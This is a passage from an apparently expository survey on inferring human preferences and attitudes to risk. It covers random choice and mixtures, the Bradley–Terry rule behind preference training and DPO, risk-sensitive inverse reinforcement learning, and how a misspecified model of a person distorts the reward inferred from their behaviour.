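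They also compared the mixtures people wanted with their inconsistency in repeated choices. In the experiment, 103 people chose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs on four scattered occasions. Later, they could choose a mixture of the two lotteries in each pair, setting the odds of getting each one in steps of a quarter. In 945 cases, someone chose a mixture that gave both lotteries some chance, but the person's four earlier choices had matched those odds in only 15% of these cases. If people had been choosing at random with the odds they wanted, about 40% would have matched, since four random draws often don't reproduce the odds exactly. In 61% of the cases, the person had chosen the same lottery all four times.

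In *Beyond Noise*, however, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) report that the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the inconsistency. They replicated Agranov and Ortoleva's findings, and found that people randomised more when prominent features of the lotteries conflicted, such as the chances of the best and worst results.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested more directly whether people want the mixtures they make. Participants used a slider to mix two lotteries, and about half of their answers were real mixtures. Later, they could mix one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Someone who really wanted her mixture should now put all the weight on it. Someone whose slider position only reflected a noisy preference should lean towards the same original lottery as before. For example, if she first put 70% on lottery A, she should put at least half the weight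 on A when the alternative is her mixture.

Adeney classified an answer as showing a taste for mixing if the person put at least 90% of the weight on their own earlier mixture. Of the answers, 14.8% met this test and 75.7% fitted noisy choice, with some fitting both. Random slider positions would have met the test 18.2% of the time, so there is little sign of a taste for mixing. Adeney told another group that their own mixtures would come back, and 23.7% of that group's answers met the test. Some people may therefore want their mixtures but not recognise them.

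The 75.7% of answers that fit noisy choice are weaker evidence for noise than they seem. An even split in the first part counts as noisy choice whatever the person does afterwards, and even splits make up about 40% of these answers. Among uneven splits, about 65% of answers fit noisy choice, compared with the 55% that random positions would have given.

How best to act on a person's behalf depends on which explanation is correct. If she chooses A 70% of the time because of noise, she is better off with A, but if she wants a mixture, she is better off with a 70% chance of A. Adeney recommends giving people the option they choose most often. This seems a sensible default because people's repeated choices rarely match the mixtures they ask for. An experiment that Adeney cites also supports it. People mixed two amounts of money, and over 70% of the mixtures left some chance of getting the smaller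 one, which few people would want an assistant to arrange for them.

### The choice rule behind preference training

Developers of language models also use the logit rule. They often train a model on comparisons, in which people see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The *Bradley–Terry rule* assumes that people pick answer *y* over answer *y*′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)])),

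where *r* is now the reward of an answer, not risk aversion. This is the logit rule with β = 1 and rewards in place of expected utilities.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use this rule to estimate rewards from the comparisons. They then train the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate estimate of rewards, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DPO Unchained*. Once training has found the best trade-off between reward and penalty, an answer's reward equals the logarithm of a ratio plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The ratio is the trained model's probability of giving that answer divided by the reference model's. The shared term cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. For example, if training doubles the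 probability of one answer and halves that of another, their rewards differ by ln 4, and the rule predicts that people pick the first answer 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the model until such predictions fit the comparisons as well as possible.

The choice rule determines how large a difference in reward an 80% majority implies. It gives the same difference whether four people in five always pick the first answer and the fifth never does, or all five are unsure and each picks it 80% of the time.

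Zhou and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in July 2025, replace Bradley–Terry with weaker axioms. Bradley–Terry assumes that a person always picks one of the two answers. The weaker axioms let her abstain, for instance when the answers are too different to compare, but limit when she can do so. If she compares a zoo with a library and a maze with the library without abstaining, and prefers the zoo and the maze to the library, she must also be willing to choose between the zoo and the maze.

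Another axiom, which they call monotonicity in a third sense of the word, concerns the strength of preferences. Suppose people pick A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, and D over E and E over F 60% of the time each. The axiom requires that they pick A over C at least as often as D over F. Bradley–Terry satisfies this axiom too, but it also fixes the exact figures, at 84% for A over C and 69% for D over F.

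The axioms still rule out a preference for mixing. Zhou and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing a mixture of two answers over some alternative is the average of the chances for each answer, weighted by the odds in the mixture. Under this assumption, people can't choose a mixture more than half the time against both of its parts. The assumption is harmless if the developer draws one of the two answers at random and shows people only that one, because the average then follows from the random draw. If people instead choose between the lotteries themselves, it is a substantive assumption about their behaviour.

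Zhou and colleagues prove that a broad class of training methods is compatible with any model of choice that satisfies their axioms. Developers therefore don't have to assume the Bradley–Terry model to justify using these methods. But the proof doesn't establish which model describes the people who compare the answers. To find out, developers would need to study how those people choose, for example by showing them the same pair of answers more than once.

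## Inferring rewards from sequences of risky actions

A commuter can take a back road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a motorway, which takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 100 minutes when there is a jam. The motorway takes 28 minutes on average, but she takes the back road. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm that assumes risk neutrality compares only the averages, so it can't attribute her choice to the risk of a jam. It must infer that she likes the back road enough to travel at least two minutes longer on average, even if she chose it only to avoid the risk.

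This becomes a problem when the traffic changes. Suppose the algorithm uses a Boltzmann model with β = 0.2 per minute, and she takes the back road nine days out of ten. To fit that frequency, the model has to value her liking for the back road at 13 minutes. On a public holiday there are no jams for her to avoid, and the motorway takes 20 minutes for certain. The algorithm still sends her down the back road, because it counts that 30-minute drive as 17 minutes, and she arrives ten minutes later than she would have by motorway.

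Assigning a very low reward to a 100-minute trip would avoid this mistake. But IRL usually adds up a separate reward for each stretch of road, so a minute in traffic lowers the total reward by the same amount whether it is the tenth minute of the trip or the ninetieth.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error by simulating a robot that moves among pedestrians and occasionally hits one. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions. From these comparisons, two algorithms tried to learn how much the users cared about five features of the results, such as progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. One averaged the reward over the possible results. The other used cumulative prospect theory and estimated the users' attitudes to risk along with the reward.

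When users followed cumulative prospect theory, the prospect-theory algorithm chose much better actions for them, and the averaging algorithm's error stayed higher even with more data. When users averaged, the averaging algorithm did better because it had less to estimate. Tung and colleagues suggest that the averaging algorithm distorts the reward to explain users' caution. This is plausible, but they measured the quality of the chosen actions, not the error in the inferred rewards, and they haven't yet tested this with people.

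### Coherent risk measures

Anirudha Majumdar, Sumeet Singh and two co-authors proposed an early remedy in 2017. In an extended version, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that a person reduces each uncertain cost to a single number, its risk, and picks the action with the lowest risk. They require this number to be a *coherent risk measure*, which means that it satisfies four axioms:

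- If one cost is never higher than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher either.
- Adding a certain amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk.
- Multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

One such measure is *conditional value-at-risk*, the average of the worst share α of results. Suppose the commuter judges each road by the worst half of her trips. Out of 100 motorway trips, the worst 50 are 10 that take 100 minutes and 40 that take 20, for an average of 36 minutes. She therefore takes the back road on ordinary days and the motorway on holidays, and the observer doesn't need to assume that she likes the back road.

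With this measure, she takes the back road whenever α is below 0.8. If she switches to the motorway when the chance of a jam falls to 5%, α must be at least 0.4. Observing her choices at different levels of risk narrows down her attitude to risk.

A theorem from finance says that a coherent risk measure equals the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions. For example, a commuter who considers only the worst half of her trips acts like someone who thinks the chance of a jam could be anything up to 20% and prepares for the worst. Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model covers both dislike of risk and distrust of the odds. The difference still matters to someone acting on her behalf, because a reliable traffic forecast would change her mind if she distrusts the odds but not if she dislikes the risk.

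For single decisions, Singh and colleagues infer the set of distributions by linear programming. If the observer already knows the cost function, the model's predictions eventually match the person's behaviour exactly. For sequences of decisions, they estimate both the cost function and the risk measure by maximum likelihood. They tested this with ten people, who drove a simulated car behind an erratic driver, trying to stay as close as possible without colliding. After about a minute of driving from each person, the algorithm could mimic styles ranging from very cautious to risk-neutral. It predicted the drivers better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible.

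The first axiom is a weak form of monotonicity. It compares costs event by event, so it implies respect for first-order dominance only if the person doesn't care which event causes a cost. It also allows her to be indifferent when one lottery is clearly better. If she looks only at the worst 5% of trips, a road with a 10% chance of a 100-minute jam is as bad to her as one with a 50% chance. An observer couldn't learn from her choice between those two roads whether she likes short trips.

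The second axiom means that earlier delays don't affect her choice. If she lost 40 minutes on a train before reaching the car, those 40 minutes add equally to the risk of both roads. But real people might choose differently after such a delay, for instance because they are already late and another hour hardly matters.

### Utility of the total reward

Lazzati and Metelli allow for this by applying a utility function *U* to the total reward from the whole sequence. In their model, a person with *H* steps to take chooses the policy that maximises the average of

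*U*(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*<sub>*H*</sub>),

where *r*₁ is the reward from the first step, and so on. The rewards describe the task, and the shape of *U* describes her attitude to risk. Since *U* always increases with the total, the model satisfies the strict form of monotonicity. It also satisfies independence, because it applies expected utility to the totals, so it can't explain Allais's choices.

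The person in the earlier example can take a safe €50 or a risky action that pays €150 or nothing. We assume that the two results of the risky action are equally likely and that her utility is the square root of her total earnings. If she has earned nothing so far, the safe action has an expected utility of 7.07 and the risky one 6.12, so she takes the safe action. If she has already earned €1,000, the expected utilities are 32.40 and 32.77, so she takes the risk. Her best action depends on her past earnings because they determine which part of her utility curve she is on.

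An analyst could try to make ordinary IRL work by including past earnings in the state. Lazzati and Metelli object that the number of possible earnings totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the reward is unknown, the analyst can't calculate the total, so the state would have to include the person's entire history. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms keep the problem manageable by rounding the totals.

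They also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step task, given different amounts of past reward. Ten let the past reward affect their choice, which standard IRL models do not allow. The sample was small and unusual, and the participants described their actions instead of taking them.

### Which utility functions the behaviour leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer already knows the reward and wants to learn only *U*. Even then, behaviour in one environment doesn't generally determine *U*. They define the *feasible set* as the set of utility functions that make the observed policy optimal, and prove that functions in this set can imply different behaviour in other environments.

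The numbers in this example come from their proof, with the rewards converted to euros. A person chooses a wide gamble, which pays €0, €25, €75 or €100 with equal probability, over a narrow one, which pays €25 or €75 with equal probability.

| | Utility function 1 | Utility function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 0 |
| €25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| €75 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| €100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Wide gamble | 0.505 | 0.748 |
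| Narrow gamble | 0.015 | 0.500 |
| 30% chance of €100 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

Both functions explain her choice, and watching her repeat it many times wouldn't help the observer decide between them. But the functions predict different choices if a 30% chance of €100 replaces the narrow gamble. Under function 1, she cares about little except reaching €100, so she takes the 30% chance. Under function 2, she also values €75, so she stays with the wide gamble.

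A second environment is informative for the same reason. Her original choice shows that the utilities of €25 and €75 add up to at most the utility of €100. If she also prefers the wide gamble to the 30% chance, that sum must be at least a fifth of the utility of €100, which rules out function 1.

Lazzati and Metelli prove four negative results about demonstrations from a single environment, each showing that two utility functions in the feasible set can disagree.

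- When the odds change, they can recommend entirely different policies, as in the example.
- The same can happen when the rewards change and the odds stay the same.
- In the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one function can fall short of the best by at least 1 under the other, on a scale from 0 to the number of steps.
- They can also differ by 1 in the value they give to some policy in the original environment.

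An observer who picks any utility function that fits may therefore fail to predict the person, to imitate her, or to judge how good a course of action is for her.

Their positive result is that an observer can identify the person's utility function, once its values at zero and at the maximum total are fixed. This holds if the task has at least three states, two actions and two steps, and the observer knows all of the person's optimal deterministic policies for every combination of starting state, odds and rewards. As the chance of the maximum total varies across these combinations, it reaches a point where the person finds it exactly as good as a sure €75. That chance gives the utility of €75, and the observer can find the utility of any other amount in the same way.

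No real observer has that much data, and the result holds only if the person maximises expected utility. If she weights probabilities, the same method mixes up her probability weights with her utility, as it does in single choices.

With a finite amount of data, Lazzati and Metelli use two algorithms. One checks whether a proposed utility function fits the demonstrations from all the environments, and the other searches for a function that fits. The search computes the best policy for its current guess and compares the resulting totals with the person's. It then lowers the utility of totals that the policy reaches more often than the person does, and raises the utility of those it reaches less often. Halving the search's guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many demonstrations. The observer must also be able to sample what each action leads to. When Lazzati and Metelli ran the search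 on their colleagues' answers, large updates to the utility function worked best. They attribute this to the fact that many utility functions fit behaviour in a single environment.

An observer who only wants to copy the person might skip inferring the utility function. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) notes that Lazzati and Metelli's imitation approach struggles with demonstrations from a single environment. But the copy's actions must still depend on past reward. Muni, Derman and colleagues show in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* that standard imitation methods can't capture all the policies that are optimal for risk-sensitive people. Even with a perfect copy of the commuter's weekday driving, an assistant still wouldn't know which road she wants on a holiday.

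Learning the reward and the attitude to risk together is harder. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, do this for traders in a continuous auction, where a buyer may bid low because he doesn't value the good much or because he is willing to risk missing the trade. They first train a model to imitate the bids and offers in a large dataset, and use it to build simulated markets. In these markets, they use reinforcement learning to find how a trader with given valuations and attitude to risk would behave. They then look for the valuations and attitudes that best explain the data. Their method substantially reduced the error in inferring real people's valuations, which is more direct evidence than most work in this area provides.

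### Learning a distribution of rewards

The methods above treat the reward for an action in a given state as fixed, but *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) treats it as random and describes an algorithm that tries to learn its whole distribution.

Standard IRL compares average returns, which reveal little about how rewards vary. Suppose a person's behaviour gives returns of 1, 3 and 5 equally often, and another policy gives 2, 3 and 4. The averages are equal, but if we compare the returns in order, the person's lowest return is 1 below the other policy's, so the person's returns don't dominate. Wu and colleagues average such shortfalls over the whole distribution, which gives one third here. Their algorithm adjusts the reward distributions to make the shortfalls as small as possible, and updates its own policy using a risk measure the analyst chooses in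 advance, such as the average of the worst results.

The first test of the algorithm used a simulated agent in a small grid with two goals, one of which gave a variable reward. The agent was risk-averse and chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. From these runs the algorithm recovered both the average reward and the high variance at the other goal, while a method that matched only averages missed the variance. But the algorithm assumed that the agent was risk-averse, which happened to be correct. If it had assumed risk neutrality, it would probably have inferred a lower average reward at the variable goal to explain why the agent avoided it.

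In a second test, the researchers used 159 sequences of behaviour from mice that were exploring freely. The average rewards the algorithm inferred correlated at about 0.3 with the mice's recorded dopamine levels, and the inferred distributions had roughly the right shape. The researchers also trained simulated robots to avoid rare, large penalties, and gave the algorithm ten demonstrations from each. For one running robot, the original scored 3,540, the algorithm's copy 3,469, and a copy made by simple imitation 2,828. Several of the competing methods assumed risk neutrality, so the comparison favoured an algorithm built for cautious robots.

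The method relies on monotonicity twice. The risk measure never ranks a return above one that dominates it, and the learning step searches for rewards under which the observed behaviour comes as close as possible to dominating the alternatives.

### Choosing the questions

An observer who can design the environments needs fewer of them. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the commuter looks at the worst half or the worst 30% of her trips. At a 10% chance of a jam, she takes the back road in either case, so the observer learns nothing from her choice. At 5%, the motorway's risk is 28 minutes if she looks at the worst half and about 33 if she looks at the worst 30%, so she takes the back road only in the second case.

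*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) builds a method on this idea. The observer starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk measure. The risk measures are mixtures of averages over the worst results. In each round, the observer sets the odds, and the person shows which action she considers best. Under some technical assumptions, the observer eventually identifies the right candidate even with random questions, provided it is on the list. In simulations, the observer identified it much faster with well-chosen questions.

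Cheng and colleagues also cover long sequences of decisions, where the observer has to learn how much the person discounts the future and see her full policy in each environment. They assume that she applies her risk measure afresh at each step, so past costs don't affect her choices, but ten of the 15 colleagues whom Lazzati and Metelli studied didn't behave that way.

People also make mistakes when they answer questions, so the method in Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, never rules out a candidate because of one answer. The observer asks the person to choose between two gambles, usually ones that best separate the two leading candidates. In their simulations, when two candidates predict different answers, the person's answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 1.22. If the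 person follows her preference 60% of the time, 100 such questions give about 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The 20 extra right answers favour the true candidate by about 55 to 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that the probability assigned to the true candidate approaches one exponentially fast, as long as the person follows her preference more than half the time by some fixed margin. In simulations, the algorithm needed about 100 questions when agents followed their preference 60% of the time. A real client of an investment service might lose patience long before answering that many. When the true risk measure wasn't on the list, the algorithm became almost certain that a similar one was correct, so its confidence doesn't show that the list included the true measure.

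The candidates in this method needn't satisfy monotonicity. One is the *range*, the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss. A commuter who minimised the range of her travel times would prefer a road that always takes 100 minutes to one that takes 20 or 30.

### What gifts and votes would require

The table shows which conditions each method imposes on how people rank uncertain total costs or rewards. "Weak" means that people can be indifferent between a lottery and one that strictly dominates it.

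| Method | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory (Tung and colleagues) | Not required | Strict |
| Coherent risk measures (Singh and colleagues) | Not required | Weak |
| Utility of the total (Lazzati and Metelli) | Required | Strict |
| Distributional IRL (Wu and colleagues) | Not required | Weak |
| Chosen questions (Cheng and colleagues) | Not required | Weak |
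| Chosen questions with noise (Liu and colleagues) | Not required | Not required |

All but one of these methods assume monotonicity, so they can't handle the gifts and votes that violate it. They can handle people who aren't risk-neutral, and most can handle violations of expected utility.

Dropping monotonicity, as Liu and colleagues do, isn't enough. Suppose a dictator would rather keep $20 than give it away, but gives the stranger a 7% chance of getting it. We could fit this choice by giving a 93% chance of the better outcome more weight than certainty. But the same weights would apply when only her own money is at stake, and would imply that she would prefer a 93% chance of $100 to a certain $100. The method can't represent that she cares about the stranger's chances, or about how she sees her own choice.

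One remedy is to add a term for the act itself, as the models of mixed motives do. An IRL reward can depend on the action as well as the state, so an algorithm could attribute to the resident a reward for voting for the tax. To separate the value of the vote from the value of the tax, the observer again needs data in which the implementation probability *p* varies.

Suppose someone chooses between A and B. Let *x* be how much more she values outcome B, and *d* how much she values the act of choosing A. If she maximises expected utility apart from Boltzmann noise, then

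ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = β(*d* − *px*).

This is a straight line in *p*, so two values of *p* are enough to estimate β*d* and β*x*. For example, if she chooses A 73% of the time when *p* is 1% and 27% of the time when *p* is 100%, the left-hand side falls from about 1 to about −1. Outcome B is then worth about twice as much to her as the act of choosing A. Carelessness at low odds can't explain this pattern by itself, because it would move her choices toward 50% but not past it.

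The observer can test the model with a third value of *p*. The model predicts that she chooses A about half the time when *p* is 50%. If she doesn't, the value of the act may depend on the odds, and the observer needs a term for the whole lottery, like those in Saito's and Borah's models.

As with Holt's gambles, the test is safe only if each option has a certain outcome. Suppose an app follows the commuter's choice of road half the time and otherwise books her a train that takes 20 minutes. The worst half of her trips then averages 28 minutes if she asks for the motorway and 30 if she asks for the back road. So she switches to the motorway because of her attitude to risk, not because she values the act of choosing.

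She also has to know the implementation probability before she chooses. If the app overrides her without warning, her requests will be the same no matter how often it does this, even if she cares a lot about the act.

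## How a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward

The algorithm that sent the commuter down the back road on a public holiday had accurate data about her driving. But it assumed she cared only about average travel time, so it mistook her caution for a liking for the back road. This error is called *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model of a person and how that person chooses. No model of human choice is exactly right, so an observer needs to know how far such errors can distort the inferred reward, and whether more data would reveal them.

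### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal the reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function and her *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and so includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation knows only her policy, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same policy.

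Some of these combinations have opposite rewards. The commuter may want short, predictable trips and choose the best road for them. She would make the same choices if she wanted long, unpredictable trips and always chose the worst road for those. More generally, suppose planner *p* turns reward *R* into her policy. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. Then −*p* turns −*R* into the same policy, because the two minus signs cancel. If she actually wants short, predictable trips, an assistant that inferred −*R* would look for the worst trips for her.

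The same behaviour can fit opposite rewards even when the planner paired with each reward is plausible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe he has the tens because he seems so confident. We could test this by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but we would have to assume that she then acts sensibly on what she knows.

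If we assume nothing about a person's planner, every reward function fits her behaviour, because her planner might ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted. So whatever an assistant does, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss. Observing her for longer can't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows her whole policy.

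### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so −*p* with −*R* is about as simple as *p* with *R*.

Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the true one:

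- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces her policy.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a description of her policy. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because we can compute the policy from any planner and reward that explain it. A realistic explanation also has to specify how far she falls short of what she wants in each situation. For example, people change how much they will pay for goods after seeing the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of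 each such effect.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, because nobody has a complete, realistic description of a person to measure. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

### What modest assumptions can do

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an algorithm to infer what people want too.

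The experiments with money already relied on an assumption about what people prefer. Most people chose Birnbaum's worse gamble until the display lined up the tickets. Experimenters could call that choice a mistake because they assumed that people prefer £96 to £90. Without that assumption, an observer could conclude that people prefer £90 and make their mistakes when the tickets are lined up.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an algorithm could learn a person's biases along with her reward. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around random 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties, and moves sometimes went astray. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the odds of going astray.

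One algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards. Another was given no rewards. It started with an optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour, which assumes that people do roughly what is best for them. The table compares these two with three alternatives. "Reward recovered" is the share of the best possible reward that someone would get by planning perfectly for the inferred reward. The predictions are for new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

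| What the algorithm assumed | Reward recovered, all agents | Reward recovered, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Some rewards are known | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| The agent is close to optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Nothing about how close the agent is to optimal | 3% | 3% | 72% |

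The last algorithm predicted actions best but recovered almost none of the reward, much as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Making either modest assumption was enough to prevent this failure. But all these algorithms used neural networks that plan only approximately, which made them less accurate. When Shah and colleagues used nearly exact planning, they recovered 98% of the reward from the optimal agent but only 9% from the Boltzmann-rational one, for which the assumed planner was wrong. The learning algorithms also relied on each agent having the same biases in every grid, and people may have different biases in different tasks.

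### Which errors a model tolerates

Most observers assume a model of the planner, such as Boltzmann rationality, instead of trying to learn it, and hope that the model is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which departures from the standard models are harmless when the observer has unlimited data.

They use two standards for whether an inferred reward is good enough. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the commuter likes the motorway best, then the back road, then the train. An inferred reward that puts the motorway first but the train second meets only the weaker standard, and a system using it would wrongly recommend the train when the motorway is closed.

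Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when we can turn one into the other through changes of these kinds:

- Multiply all rewards by the same positive number.
- Add a reward for reaching a state and take it back when the person leaves, allowing for discounting. For example, she might gain 10 on reaching a bridge and lose 10 on leaving it.
- Move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

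A model of a person is *robust* to a departure if an observer who assumes the model still infers a good enough reward when the person departs from it in that way. The table shows which departures each model is robust to.

| Assumed model | Optimal policies still correct | Whole ranking still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | No departures | No departures |
| Boltzmann rationality | She takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | She has a different β |
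| Causal entropy maximisation | No simple description | She puts a different weight on randomising |

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can find the best policy even if the person's mistakes follow another pattern, for example if she picks at random a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses the best option. An observer who assumes she always chooses optimally can't be sure of recovering her whole ranking of policies, even if the assumption is correct, because her choices don't show how she ranks the options she rejects. None of the three models is robust to errors about the probabilities of each action's outcomes or about the discount rate.

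### A commuter who weights probabilities

Skalse and Abate don't analyse probability weighting, but when an action has two possible results, weighting works much like a mistake about the odds. Suppose the commuter treats the 10% chance of a jam as 20%. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 100 when jammed, so it seems as bad to her as a certain 36 minutes, although it takes 28 on average. She therefore usually takes the back road, which takes 30 minutes. The Boltzmann model counts the motorway as the best action because its average is better. She doesn't take it most often, so her behaviour isn't among the departures the model tolerates. If the back road took 40 minutes, she would usually take the motorway, and her weighting would not change which road looked best.

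Suppose the observer has learned that the motorway is as bad to her as a guaranteed 36 minutes, but thinks she gives a 10% chance a weight of 10%. The observer then looks for values for a clear motorway and a jammed one that average −36 at those odds.

| | Clear motorway | Jammed motorway | Average with 10% jams | Average with 20% jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −20 | −100 | −28 | −36 |
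| Jams are terrible | −20 | −180 | −36 | −52 |
| Jams are pleasant | −40 | 0 | −36 | −32 |

The observer rejects the true values and accepts either of the wrong ones. If it concludes that she finds jams pleasant, it will send her onto the motorway when a jam is certain.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even tiny errors can greatly distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Under all three standard models, an error in the assumed odds or discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, which is about as far as an unrelated reward would be. Under the Boltzmann and entropy models, a tiny change in the observed policy can lead to a reward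 that ranks policies in almost the opposite order.

The commuter's case shows how extreme the rewards must be to produce such a result. Suppose she treats a 10% chance of a jam as 11%, so that the motorway seems as bad to her as a journey that always takes 28.8 minutes. If a clear motorway has a value of −1,000 and a jammed one +8,712, the average is −28.8 when the chance of a jam is 10%, but +68 when it is 11%. The smaller the error in the odds, the more extreme the rewards must be for the error to matter.

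These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of them. Suppose the observer assumes that every minute is equally bad, and allows only for a general dislike of the motorway. It then infers a dislike worth 8 minutes, so on a holiday it treats the clear motorway as a 28-minute trip, when it takes 20. It chooses the wrong road only if the back road takes between 20 and 28 minutes. The restriction helps only if it is roughly true of her. Even moderate errors can matter. In the 2026 simulations by Tung and colleagues, the averaging algorithm kept choosing worse actions for users who weighted probabilities.

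If the observer only wants to imitate her weekday driving, either of the wrong rewards in the table is good enough. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish imitating people from finding out what they want. They doubt that anyone will ever remove misspecification completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### When small errors stay small

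Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they too prove that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In a simplified version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. An observer sees her pick 0.9 and infers that she prefers high numbers. But she may prefer low numbers and have an odd attraction to numbers extremely close to 0.9. She rarely picks from that range because it is so narrow, and the observer's model therefore describes her overall behaviour very well. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the observer sees.

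They also prove a limit on the damage. It requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. This implies that if increasing a parameter has made an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the person's choices and the model's,

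where *c* measures how strong the concavity is. Halving the divergence halves the limit. The condition can fail in simple cases, and the logit rule fails a similar one for risk aversion.

Hong and colleagues show that when a person is wrong about the odds, the divergence is at most proportional to her error. But this limit can be too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 20,000 times the product of the error, the number of actions and the largest reward.

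Their experiments are more informative about typical cases. In one, simulated agents crossed a grid with lava to reach a goal of unknown value, or stopped earlier at a square worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the agents underestimated this and headed for the goal too often. In another, the observer inferred where players of the game Lunar Lander were trying to land. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's error about the landing place shrank smoothly as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation of these people. The simulated biases showed the same pattern.

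But each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, so the observer couldn't make one extreme reward offset another, as it could in the commuter's case. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. The two groups' results are compatible, because small errors in the model of the person can be harmless when the observer already knows most of the reward but disastrous when almost any reward is possible.

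### When biases make behaviour more informative

An observer who knows a person's biases can sometimes learn more from her behaviour than from a perfectly rational person's. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a simulated driver approaching two other cars. If she plans well ahead, she merges between them whether or not she cares much about speed. If she is short-sighted and cares a lot about speed, she goes off the road to overtake, so the observer can infer how much she values speed.

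The observer began by treating four possible rewards as equally likely. After watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, it typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. After watching drivers who planned three steps ahead, it typically gave the true reward a probability of 50%.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a range of biases in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible rewards in each. At some strength, every bias except one let the observer learn more than it could from a rational agent. The exception was a bias that shrinks large gains and losses and gives losses a different weight. One of the most informative biases distorted the odds so much that an agent facing two possible results would treat a 10% chance as about 45%. The commuter's weighting might therefore help an observer who knew about it.

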